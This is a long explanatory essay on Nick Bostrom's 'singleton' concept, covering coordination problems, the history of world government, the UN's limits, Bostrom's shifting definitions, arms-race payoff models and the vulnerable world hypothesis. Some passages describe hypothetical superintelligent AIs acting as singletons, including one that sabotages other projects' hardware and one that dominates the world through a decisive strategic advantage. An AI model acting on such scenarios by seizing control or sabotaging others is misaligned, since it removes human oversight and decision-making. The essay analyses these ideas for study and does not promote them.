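# The singleton in long-run strategy: its meaning, the arguments about it, and the effect of its wording on credibility

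## The ideas needed first: coordination, world order and existential risk

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency holds power at the highest level. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the concept in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), and people who study humanity's long-term future use it to discuss whether the world will come under one authority and whether that would be good. The discussion starts from the practical question of who, if anyone, could stop every country from building a weapon that none of them wants.

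### Coordination problems

Suppose a few dozen countries have the means to build a new weapon that is expensive and very destructive. Every government would rather live in a world where nobody has it than in one where everybody does. But each government has reason to build it whatever the others do. If its neighbours build the weapon, a country without it is at their mercy. If they hold back, a country that builds alone gains an advantage, or at least some insurance in case one of them is lying. Every government reasons this way, so they all end up paying for the weapon and are all in more danger than before.

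This is a coordination problem, a situation in which parties acting in their own interests produce a result that they all like less than one they could have reached together. It can happen even if nobody is stupid or malicious. As Bostrom points out, an arms race costs a great deal even if it never leads to war.

A treaty is sometimes enough to solve a coordination problem. In 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and no world authority forced them to. A treaty against the weapon is harder to maintain, because a government that has promised not to build it still has both of its original reasons for building it, and a cheat may do enormous damage before anyone finds out. The promise is only worth much if somebody can inspect every country and punish cheating enough to outweigh the gain. Inside a country, the police and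 the courts do this. Between countries, the others would have to band together to punish the cheat, and they would face another coordination problem because each would prefer to leave the burden to someone else.

Bostrom argues that certain problems of this kind "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the top. The word "may" is important, because if treaties and inspections can solve these problems, the case for a single top authority is much weaker.

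### The highest level of a world order

Two neighbours who quarrel over a fence can go to a local court and appeal as far as the highest court in the country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) credits Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) with the classic account of sovereignty as supreme legal authority, backed by force, over a particular population and territory. When two sovereign states quarrel over a border, no court can settle the dispute unless both agree to submit to it.

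"The highest level" of a world order means the agencies that no higher authority can overrule. Today those agencies are states, and UN Geneva counts 193 of them as members of the United Nations. They differ hugely in strength, and a small state may in practice do what a large neighbour tells it to, but they are all on the same level because none has a recognised superior. States still make rules together by signing treaties, which they mostly keep, and by setting up bodies to oversee trade, disease and shipping. Political scientists call this global governance, which means making and enforcing rules across borders without a single authority above states.

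A multipolar world has two or more independent powers at the highest level. Specialists in international relations often use the word only for a world with three or more great powers and call the Cold War "bipolar", but in the debate about singletons the Cold War counts as multipolar. A world with a single top authority could still contain countries, parliaments, companies and disagreement, but the authority could settle disputes between them, ban the weapon and enforce the ban.

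### Existential risk, superintelligence and longtermism

Three further terms turn up constantly in the literature on singletons.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The *Macrostrategy Research Group* page of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded, gives nearly the same definition. The second part of the definition includes disasters that people would survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever reform or escape. This is why a singleton can appear in the argument both as a protection against existential risk and as an example of one.

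A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The usual candidate is a machine, though Bostrom also allows for a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced. He counts superintelligence among the technologies that could give one state, group or even person a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, and the philosopher William MacAskill's version makes it a key one for people alive now. Its supporters reason that future people matter as much as present ones, that there may be vastly more of them, and that some present actions will predictably affect how their lives go. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* contrasts this outlook with ordinary politics, where a commentator taking the "long-term" view thinks five or ten years ahead.

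The weapon threatens people alive today, so it is a concern even for people who are not longtermists. Longtermism adds to the concern by also counting the future that could be lost. If a catastrophe would prevent everything that could have come afterwards, then even a small reduction in its probability is very valuable, and so is avoiding any political arrangement that could go wrong and never be corrected.

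### What macrostrategy studies

The idea of a singleton developed within a field called macrostrategy. The *Macrostrategy* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, defines the field as the study of how present-day actions may influence the long-term future of humanity, and credits Bostrom with pioneering it. In practice, this means asking which large features of the world most affect that future. In his talk *Macrostrategy*, Bostrom (2016) mentioned existential risk, coming technological transformations, the limits on how far ahead anyone can predict, and "crucial considerations", which are points that could overturn a whole plan once noticed.

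Whether the world has one top authority or many is a large feature in this sense. Bostrom suggests that an intelligent species able to solve its global coordination problems may, in the long run, develop very differently from one that cannot. His suggestion concerns the ability to coordinate and leaves open which path would be better.

80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated work of this kind on the future of AI. It also notes that their conclusions are difficult to check, because there is little historical precedent and researchers often theorise about systems and political conditions that do not exist yet. The same is true of most claims about singletons. No one has observed a singleton, so the arguments rest on reasoning about incentives and on analogies with states and empires. They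 deserve less confidence than a finding about, say, how voters behave.

### World government as an idea

The political version of this idea, world government, is far older than macrostrategy. A world government is a single political authority over all humanity, with the usual institutions of a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, related ideals of human unity appear in ancient Chinese, Indian and Graeco-Roman writing.

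Dante Alighieri made the best-known medieval case for a world monarch in *De Monarchia*, in the early fourteenth century. He argued that when two rulers of equal rank fall out, neither can judge the other, so there must be a third party with wider jurisdiction over both, and ultimately a single monarch whose judgment is final. Elsewhere he explained that such a monarch would be safe because a ruler who already possesses everything has nothing left to want, and so will keep the kings content within their borders. This is the weak point of the scheme, because many rulers have wanted things other than land, and Dante provided nobody who could correct the monarch.

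After the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the system of sovereign states took firm hold in Europe, and philosophers had to ask whether any authority should stand above it. Hobbes held that individuals without a common power over them live in misery and do well to submit to one, but he did not extend this argument to states. States protect the work and trade of their subjects, he wrote, so a world of many sovereigns does not produce the same misery. He thought leagues between states were lawful and useful for as long as they lasted. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre disagreed in 1713, arguing that the same self-interest that leads people to set up a state should lead the princes of Europe into a permanent and irrevocable alliance, with a congress to settle their disputes and a joint army to march against any member that defied it.

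Jean-Jacques Rousseau, commenting on this plan in 1756, found it perfectly rational but did not expect it to happen. He thought that if the federation existed for even a single day, it would last for ever, because everyone would see the gain. But the princes would never agree to it voluntarily, so it would take a revolution to establish it, and a revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent over centuries. Rousseau objected only to how the federation would have to be established, and his objection applies to any scheme for a single world authority that has to begin from a world of rivals.

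Immanuel Kant also warned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary federation of free republics. Yet he also considered a world republic of free and equal citizens an ideal of reason, and scholars still argue about how to reconcile the two positions.

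In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, much European and American writing on world order assumed that white or "civilised" nations should run it, an association that later advocates would find awkward. In 1901 H. G. Wells, perhaps the most famous champion of a world state, imagined a "New Republic" under Anglo-American dominance. He rejected racial theories, but his world state still had a civilising mission.

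### The League of Nations and the United Nations

War moved governments to act. Bostrom calls the League of Nations and the United Nations the two most ambitious efforts so far to set up limited forms of world government, and observes that both grew directly out of the world wars. The limits on both are easy to find in their founding documents.

Under the Covenant of the League of Nations, most substantive decisions needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting. The League's Council could draw up plans for reducing armaments, but these bound no government until it adopted them. If a member went to war in breach of its promises, the others agreed to cut off trade with it at once, but the Council could only recommend what forces each government should contribute. Any member could leave on two years' notice, provided it had met its obligations. As Facing History & Ourselves'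 *The League of Nations* recounts, one great power, the United States, refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles and never joined. Germany left under Hitler, and the League failed to prevent the Second World War.

The founders of the United Nations went further and gave it, at least on paper, powers over sovereign states that no earlier body had matched. Under its Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and the Council may order an economic blockade or military action against a state that threatens the peace. President Harry Truman, who oversaw the founding, carried Tennyson's lines about a "Parliament of man, the Federation of the world" in his wallet.

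Other articles of the Charter limit much of this power. The organisation rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members and has no authority to intervene in their domestic affairs, except through enforcement measures. The General Assembly, where every state has a vote, can only make recommendations on disarmament, and the Security Council submits its plans for regulating armaments to the members as proposals. The organisation cannot tax anyone. It divides its costs among the member states, and a state that falls two years behind normally loses its vote in the Assembly.

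The largest gap concerns force. Any of the five permanent members of the Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision of substance by voting against it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or military action, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. The Charter also provided for standing agreements under which members would supply troops when the Council called for them. Harvard Law School's *Arts 43–47 Primer* (2024) states that, under the pressures of the Cold War, no state ever concluded one. An early legal record of the United Nations mentions a single attempt to work out the details, a report by military staff in April 1947. Campaigners for world federation, including Albert Einstein, tried and failed to close these gaps at the time.

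Nobody could stop every country from building such a weapon. The Security Council might stop a small state with no powerful friends, but it could not stop a permanent member or a state that a permanent member chose to shield, and those are the countries most likely to build the weapon first. An authority that could stop all of them would be something new, and it raises three questions: what exactly a singleton is, why it might matter whether one forms, and how the words people use to describe it affect the people who discuss it.

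## What counts as a singleton and what does not

Bostrom has described the singleton in several ways since 1998, and the descriptions do not always cover the same cases. A government that ruled all of Earth while independent colonies existed on Mars would be a singleton under one of his wordings but not under another.

### Four wordings, 1998 to 2014

Bostrom's *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a message sent to a mailing list on 8 September 1998, gives an early description of a singleton as a power that faces no external competition, so only physical nature and its own standards limit it. Bostrom was correcting Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who seemed to take the idea to mean a future without competition. Bostrom replied that a singleton could have a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside it if it wanted one.

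This wording covers a singleton's outside competitors but includes almost nothing about its internal organization. It also depends heavily on the word "power". Humanity as a whole has no known competitor, since nobody has found aliens, but it is divided into 193 quarrelling states and is plainly not a singleton. The September message does not explain what would make humanity one power.

On 22 November Bostrom (1998) told the list that he was still looking for a good definition of a singleton. He suggested that a singleton could contain many independent minds, such as human beings, and that the idea had more to do with global efficiency than with having a single mind. His example was a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which colonists race each other into space and burn up resources as they go. Bostrom thought this race was incompatible with a singleton because it would be wasteful for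 the world as a whole.

He did not specify what goal the efficiency would serve. He wrote that a singleton could adopt any of many goals, including letting everyone live as they like without coercion. This is a problem because every outcome is efficient for some goal. Hanson's race, for example, uses up resources very efficiently. It is wasteful only compared with an outcome that all the colonists would have preferred. On that reading, the November remarks describe a world that can escape its coordination problems.

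The 2006 paper is more specific about power. Bostrom describes a single decision-making agency at the highest level of the world order. It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Neither internal threats nor taxes appeared in the September wording. Bostrom also recasts efficiency as the ability to solve global coordination problems, which he claims every singleton has, whatever its form. He is more cautious about time as well. In 1998 he predicted in his "singleton thesis" that a permanent singleton would form fairly soon, while his 2006 hypothesis has no date, and permanence is only a possibility.

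In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom counts any kind of agency as a singleton if it can solve all major coordination problems. This definition no longer mentions taxation or territory. His examples include a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, an alien overlord, and a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. The book also gives a shorter definition that places the single agency "at the global level", and *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) repeats it. Read literally, the shorter definition would include an Earth government with rivals on Mars, which the 2006 paper expressly excludes.

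Bostrom probably meant all four wordings to express one idea, and they give the same result in easy cases. A securely established world republic meets all four, and the present system of states meets none. The wordings give different results in harder cases. Suppose a world government can crush any rebellion, tax anyone and redraw any border, but cannot stop people from emptying the oceans of fish because its own officials lie to it. It has both abilities in the 2006 paper but cannot solve a major coordination problem. An alliance of states might deal with every such problem as it arises, even though its three largest members could leave at any time. It would come close to meeting the 2014 description but fail the 2006 one, because it could not protect its own existence.

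### Applying the 2006 test

The 2006 wording is the most useful for sorting cases because a candidate can have one of the two abilities it names without the other. These are here called supremacy (the ability to prevent threats to the candidate's position) and control (the ability to govern the major features of its domain).

A democratic world republic has control as soon as its parliament can tax people everywhere and set the borders between provinces. Supremacy is harder to achieve. Elections don't prevent it, because voting out a government leaves the republic in place. But if the member countries keep their own nuclear weapons, or can leave on two years' notice as members of the League of Nations could, the republic exists only as long as they allow it to, so it is not a singleton.

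A dictator who rules the planet can certainly tax it, but generals, bodyguards and heirs can still threaten that rule. If a general replaces the dictator and inherits the whole apparatus, the same world order continues under a new head, but the singleton ends if two generals split the army and neither can beat the other. Past dictators could seldom rule out such a split. A world dictator with only twentieth-century methods of control might therefore hold the whole planet and still lack supremacy on a strict reading.

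One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton is a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice. It enforces a few background conditions, such as security from attack, and leaves everything else to the inhabitants. In *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (1998), Bostrom replied to a reader who preferred the name "noncoercive world government". He wrote that if people existed as minds running on computers, a singleton could arrange their surroundings so that nobody was physically able to injure or rob anyone else. Sebastian Hagen imagined a version closer to the present world in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. His AI lets human development go on as normal but blocks catastrophes, if necessary by sabotaging the hardware of a dangerous project without hurting anyone.

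Such a machine has supremacy because Bostrom stipulates that nothing else can threaten it or thwart its plans. It collects no taxes and draws no borders, but it still has control if it could impose a tax, because the definition concerns what an agency is able to do.

*Superintelligence* allows for a singleton that limits itself very strictly in this way, for example to upholding certain international rules. The machine in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) differs in that a constitution restricts it to particular matters, and lower levels of government periodically decide whether to renew its defined role in a layered system. It far exceeds any human institution in ability, but the lower levels keep nearly all their functions. The paper expressly excludes world government. Whether the machine would be a singleton depends on what happens when the lower levels refuse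 to renew. If it has to stop, they can overrule it and it is not at the highest level. If it could carry on regardless, it is a singleton, even if it chooses to stop.

Universal agreement on values is a more doubtful case. Bostrom suggests that all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals, and that these values and everyone who holds them would be an "agency" in the broad sense he intends. Agreement removes one source of threats, but it does not guarantee that anyone could stop a threat that did appear, such as a child who grew up to reject the common values and got hold of a dangerous weapon. People can also fight because of a value they share. If every nation believes that its own people come first, all nations in one sense have the same value, and that value leads to wars. Even people with the same impartial goal may disagree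 about the facts, or undermine each other's efforts because they cannot see what the others are doing. Convergence on values counts as a singleton only if the people who agree can also communicate, act together against a dissenter, and share out money and land when they need to.

A self-enforcing moral code requires less agreement. Bostrom describes a code under which followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. At first, people join out of conviction. Once enough have joined, even people who dislike the code are better off joining, provided that followers can tell who is cheating, so everyone may eventually join.

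Whether such a code can keep its supremacy depends on how many people defect. Followers can easily shut out a single defector, but a bloc of defectors large enough to trade among themselves could live comfortably without the followers. The members of the League of Nations made a similar rule when they promised to cut off trade with an aggressor, but it did not deter the aggressors of the 1930s. How much the code controls depends on how much it prescribes. A rule against lying, for example, would not settle taxes or borders. Bostrom therefore requires a code detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, and no existing moral code comes close.

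The United Nations meets neither condition for being a singleton. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself, and the organisation can neither tax people nor allocate territory.

The United States between 1945 and 1949 is a harder case, because it alone had nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article that retells a chapter of *Superintelligence*, presents this monopoly as an opportunity to create a singleton, either by a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union or by building a world government with America at its centre. That opportunity did not make the United States a singleton, because the Soviet government made its own decisions throughout, and Washington did not stop it from building the bomb it tested in 1949.

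Members of the reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have gone further. Joshua Fox thought it might have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another commenter, Lumifer, pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He argued that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it, even if the bombers had got through. Lumifer's objection is strong, though nobody can test it. Fox's scenario still requires a war. The quiet machine also collects no world taxes, but nobody can resist it when it decides to act.

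Under the Baruch plan of 1946, as Dialogue Review describes it, the United States would have handed over its nuclear capacity to an international agency under the United Nations, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. The plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the American side could easily outvote his own. An agency with the world's only nuclear weapons, and no member able to veto its penalties, would have had much of the supremacy that a singleton needs. It would still have lacked control, because the states would have kept their powers over taxes and territory.

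Bostrom says a world government is not a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations are within reach. Such a government may tax and police the Earth perfectly and still have equals. A singleton could therefore lose its status without anything on Earth changing, if somebody else arrived. Bostrom does allow for many singletons in the universe, as long as they are too far apart to have any causal contact. But a colony whose signals take forty years to arrive is in causal contact with Earth, even though each side might be unable to attack or govern the other, and the definition does not settle how to count them.

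### Taxation without sovereignty

Taxation is a poor guide to what counts as a singleton, even though it looks like the most concrete item in the definition. The medieval Catholic Church collected tithes, in principle a tenth of what people produced, across kingdoms that were often at war with one another. It was nowhere near a singleton, because kings could defy it and it could not make them keep the peace. The European Union likewise draws income from customs duties, though its members are separate states and one has left.

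These examples do not refute the definition, because a singleton needs supremacy as well as control. But they suggest a more interesting possibility, a world body that lacks general sovereignty and deals with only one danger. For example, international inspectors could have the power to enter any laboratory and stop work on microbes that could kill everyone, while countries went on making their own laws and even fighting their own wars. This would allow much more variety than a world state, and perhaps give less opportunity for tyranny.

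The hard case is a country that is losing a war and orders the inspectors to leave. If they can close its laboratories anyway, they have more force than a desperate state has on its own soil, and little stops them from taking over the rest of its government. They would then be a singleton that chooses to keep to a narrow job. If the country can expel them, the inspectorate is a valuable part of global governance but not a singleton. A body that could overrule every state on one matter but could not extend its power to others would need a third party to hold it back, and that third party would have a better claim to be the singleton.

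### Six neighbouring ideas

People often use "singleton" as a synonym for one of several older or narrower terms. For each term, the middle column of the table gives a case that fits the term but is not a singleton, and the last column gives a singleton that does not fit the term.

| Term | Fits the term, but is not a singleton | Is a singleton, but does not fit the term |
|---|---|---|
| World government: one political authority, with the organs of a state, over all humanity | A government of all humanity with an alien civilisation in reach | A machine that enforces only background rules |
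| World state: a sovereign state whose law covers everyone | A world emperor whose governors all acknowledge him and ignore his orders | A self-enforcing moral code |
| Hegemony: one state dominates others that remain independent | The United States after the Cold War, which did not stop North Korea from building a nuclear bomb | A world republic in which no country outranks another |
| Global governance: rules across borders without an authority above states | The Montreal Protocol | A world dictatorship |
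| Decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough for complete world domination | A state that has such a lead and lets its rivals catch up | A federation of equals that formed by consent |
| Lock-in: nobody can any longer change a set of values or institutions | Several powers with impregnable defences and unalterable constitutions | A world republic whose voters can rewrite its constitution |

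The categories of singleton and world government overlap, but neither contains the other. Bostrom writes that a world government is only one type of singleton among many, which is slightly too simple because he excludes a world government that has independent neighbours within reach. Many writers use "world state" and "world government" interchangeably, but the difference matters here because sovereignty is a legal status and does not guarantee supremacy, which depends on actual power. For example, an emperor may have every legal title and be unable to remove a governor.

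The boundary between a singleton and global governance is less clear than the table suggests. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines how humanity might avoid a future that competition creates and almost nobody would choose. It names three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. A defensive advantage does not make a singleton, because it involves no joint decisions. Multilateral coordination might become one if states had no real option of leaving and could not break the rules and get away with it, since their arrangement would then resemble Bostrom's self-enforcing code.

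A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over rivals, while a singleton is an arrangement of the whole world. Bostrom distinguishes the two in *Superintelligence*, where he discusses what might dissuade a human organisation with such an advantage from creating a singleton. They become harder to separate as the advantage grows. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sharpens Bostrom's definition of the advantage so that the leader must have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. A state in that position might leave everyone else alone for years, and so have the advantage without being a singleton. But if it means to stay ahead, it will have to stop rivals from developing certain weapons, and it becomes a singleton by enforcing that rule on the whole world.

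Lock-in is different from a singleton, but the two are easy to confuse because some summaries include the word "permanently" in the definition of a singleton. The 2006 paper says only that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. An agency that can defeat every challenge can presumably last as long as it wants, but it may also change its values, share out its powers or dissolve itself.

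### "A single controlling agent"

Writers on AI often narrow the definition to a single agent, usually a machine, that controls the world. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) presents Bostrom's singleton as a centralised intelligence that has come to dominate all decision-making. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) attributes to him a definition based on one artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the all-round ability of a human mind, that has a decisive strategic advantage over humans and other AIs. Takahashi also reserves the phrase "singleton scenario" for a single superintelligence. *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) instead narrows the idea to a government, describing Bostrom's 2006 paper as a discussion of the advantages and disadvantages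 of a world republic.

The shorthand is wrong because Bostrom's agency is single only at the highest level. It may consist of many people or machines, and there may be any number of independent agents below it. Writers who overlook this sometimes reject the singleton and then propose something close to one. The 2019 paper requires every AGI to be safe, not just most of them, and suggests handing the problem to a consortium of AGIs that share humanity's values. To keep every AGI safe, the consortium would need the power to stop any of them. The 2017 paper recommends a body modeled on Switzerland's seven-member council, so that no single individual or entity can endanger everyone. Such a council would still decide as one agency. The proposed regulator would be too weak to be a singleton, however many members it had.

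A third example comes from KatjaGrace's reading group, where a commenter quoted a 2007 talk by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro as an alternative to the singleton. Omohundro hoped for a large ecology of humans and intelligent machines under a constitution that everyone follows. AIs would monitor one another, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the law. If this worked everywhere and nobody could escape it, it would be the self-enforcing code that the 2006 paper counts as a singleton.

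*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* objects that rigid top-down control creates pressure to challenge it, and that nature favours decentralised networks of cooperating parts. This is a reasonable objection to a world commander who issues orders about everything, but it does not apply to a decentralised singleton. Bostrom warned in 2006 against assuming that a singleton must be as rigid and unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy.

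### How a plural society can be one agent

A liberal democracy contains millions of people who want different things, but it signs treaties as one party. Procedures such as elections and parliamentary votes turn their disagreements into decisions, and enough people comply. Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democracy, and adds that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. In this limited sense, a plural world could be one agent without anyone giving up their opinions.

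A decision-making procedure can produce inconsistent decisions. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed how this can happen under majority voting. Suppose that three equal blocs in a world parliament must choose what to do with a surplus. The first bloc ranks settling Mars first, cleaning the oceans second and refunding the money third. The second ranks the oceans first, the refund second and Mars third. The third ranks the refund first, Mars second and the oceans third. Two of the three blocs prefer Mars to the oceans, two prefer the oceans to the refund, and two prefer the refund to Mars. Every option loses to another, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes. Such a parliament could be the only authority on Earth and still have no stable preference among its options.

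The EA Forum's entry on the singleton, drawing on the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), counts humanity as a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. This standard does not require any particular institution, so universal agreement on values qualifies more easily than it does under the 2006 test. But it is stricter in one respect, because a world parliament that kept reversing its decisions might have supremacy and control and still not behave coherently.

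A lot depends on the word "roughly". States on both sides of the Cold War worked together to eradicate smallpox, so humanity acted somewhat like a coherent agent for that purpose, but not on nuclear weapons in the same years. Ord's reading therefore has to mean coherence across most of the important matters at once. *Superintelligence 8*, another instalment of the reading group, similarly defines "singleton" as internally coordinated and having no opponents. It defines "wise" separately, as patient and alert to existential risks, so a singleton can be well coordinated in pursuit of something foolish.

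Distance sets a physical limit on coherence. Takahashi points out that no agent can respond faster than signals travel between its parts, and that proven results in computer science limit how consistent scattered machines can stay while also answering promptly. He is writing about machine intelligence, but the signal limit applies to any government. The branches of an agency spread over several star systems could not consult its centre in an emergency and would have to act on rules they already had. Over those distances, the moral code is a better model of a singleton than the commander.

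### Whether the idea is too elastic

The concept of a singleton may be too loose to be useful, since it covers a tyrant, a parliament, a hidden machine and a shared morality. In KatjaGrace's reading group, diegocaleiro proposed that a singleton could even be a specialist, able only to hold back the pressures of evolutionary competition. He thought this was the original point of the concept. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that he did not see why such a limited singleton would be very important, and was not sure what it would even mean.

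Christiano's doubt is justified. To hold back evolutionary competition everywhere, an agency would have to prevent any group from multiplying or seizing resources at the expense of the rest. It would need power over reproduction, property and territory, and enough force to defeat anyone who objected. An agency with only this task would therefore either have the control that the 2006 paper requires of a singleton or be unable to do the task.

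The more serious problem is circularity. Bostrom argues that some coordination problems may be unsolvable without a singleton. If "singleton" means anything that can solve all the major coordination problems, as the 2014 wording suggests, then the argument cannot fail. Even a successful system of treaties would not count against it, because defenders of the argument could call that system a singleton. The 2006 wording avoids this problem because it defines a singleton by supremacy and control, which leaves open whether the world could solve its coordination problems without one.

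Because the definition is broad, Bostrom's prediction that a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually covers gradual convergence on shared values and self-enforcing moral codes. Someone who expects these but thinks a world government very unlikely could agree with him.

Bostrom keeps the concept broad because the ability to coordinate may shape a species' long-run path whatever structure provides it. That is a good reason to have a general word, but what is true of one kind of singleton may not be true of another, just as spiders and sharks are both predators but hunt differently. The history of dictatorships, for example, is evidence about world dictatorships, but very weak evidence about a machine that enforces three rules and otherwise leaves people alone.

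## The argument from arms races and dangerous technologies

Bostrom's main argument for wanting a singleton has three premises: some global coordination problems threaten everyone, a world of independent powers at the highest level may be unable to solve them, and a singleton could solve them. Anyone who accepts all three has a reason to want a good singleton, although the harm a singleton might do could outweigh that reason. Bostrom's list of such problems begins with arms races and also includes a wasteful race to settle space and harmful directions in evolution.

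### An arms race in numbers

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to build a dangerous weapon. The table lists both countries' scores for each of the four possible outcomes, with A's score first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing gets A one more point in both cases, so A races. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 instead of the 3 they would have had if both had restrained.

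Now suppose that inspectors catch a racing country with probability d, and that it then faces a penalty that lowers its payoff by F. Racing then lowers its payoff by dF on average. Against a rival that restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 − dF by racing. Against a rival that races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 − dF by racing. Restraint is the better choice in both cases if dF is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of the countries that race, a penalty of 3 is enough. If they catch one in twenty, the penalty has to be more than 20, and a government may doubt that anyone would carry out such a harsh penalty.

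This calculation depends on detection and penalties, not on who employs the inspectors. They could work for a world government, a treaty organisation, or a group of countries with good satellites. A treaty that secured both detection and penalties would therefore serve as well as a singleton.

The two countries might even avoid a race by themselves. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and each threatens to race for ever if it catches the other racing. A country that cheats and is found out within the year gains one point in that year and loses two in every later year. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if its government cares very little about the future.

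This changes when losing the race is fatal. Suppose a country that restrains while its rival races gets −100 instead of 0. If A is sure that B will restrain, an expected penalty just above 1 is still enough to deter A from racing. But if A expects B to race, racing is worth 101 points more than restraint, and no ordinary penalty can outweigh that. Both countries may prefer mutual restraint and still race because neither trusts the other. The threat to punish a cheat next year is also useless if the victim will not survive to carry it out.

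### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends this reasoning from known weapons to future inventions. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

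Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess why. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, after the first few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated all the glass they could find and raided homes for the rest.

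Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets this threshold below existential catastrophe because even people who value privacy or national sovereignty might give up some of either to prevent a disaster of that size.

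The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
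3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. In "easy nukes" (Type 1), a destructive technology becomes easy enough for the apocalyptic residual to obtain and use. If almost anyone could destroy a city, hundreds of people acting separately would probably each destroy one. Together they could destroy civilisation, even if none of them could do it alone.

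In "safe first strike" (Type 2a), the version of the arms race with the −100 payoff, powerful actors such as states gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction. Many nuclear strategists think the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers could be reasonably sure of retaliating, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect, whoever fired first might have survived almost unharmed.

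In the "worse global warming" scenario (Type 2b), many people each do slight damage. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so that ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing would raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees.

The last type, "surprising strangelets" (Type 0), is an accident, named after a hypothetical physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Bostrom uses a 1954 American bomb test to show how experts can miscalculate. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. In a pure Type 0 case, even well-coordinated actors would go ahead, because they would believe the benefits outweighed the risk. A singleton would therefore protect against this only if it was also more careful or better informed than its predecessors.

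Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. He treats the two as ends of a range with many positions in between.

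### How small risks add up

Suppose that each new invention carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of surviving 69 inventions is then about 50 per cent, and the chance of surviving a hundred is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If better precautions cut the risk to 0.1 per cent per invention, the chance of surviving a hundred would rise to about 90 per cent.

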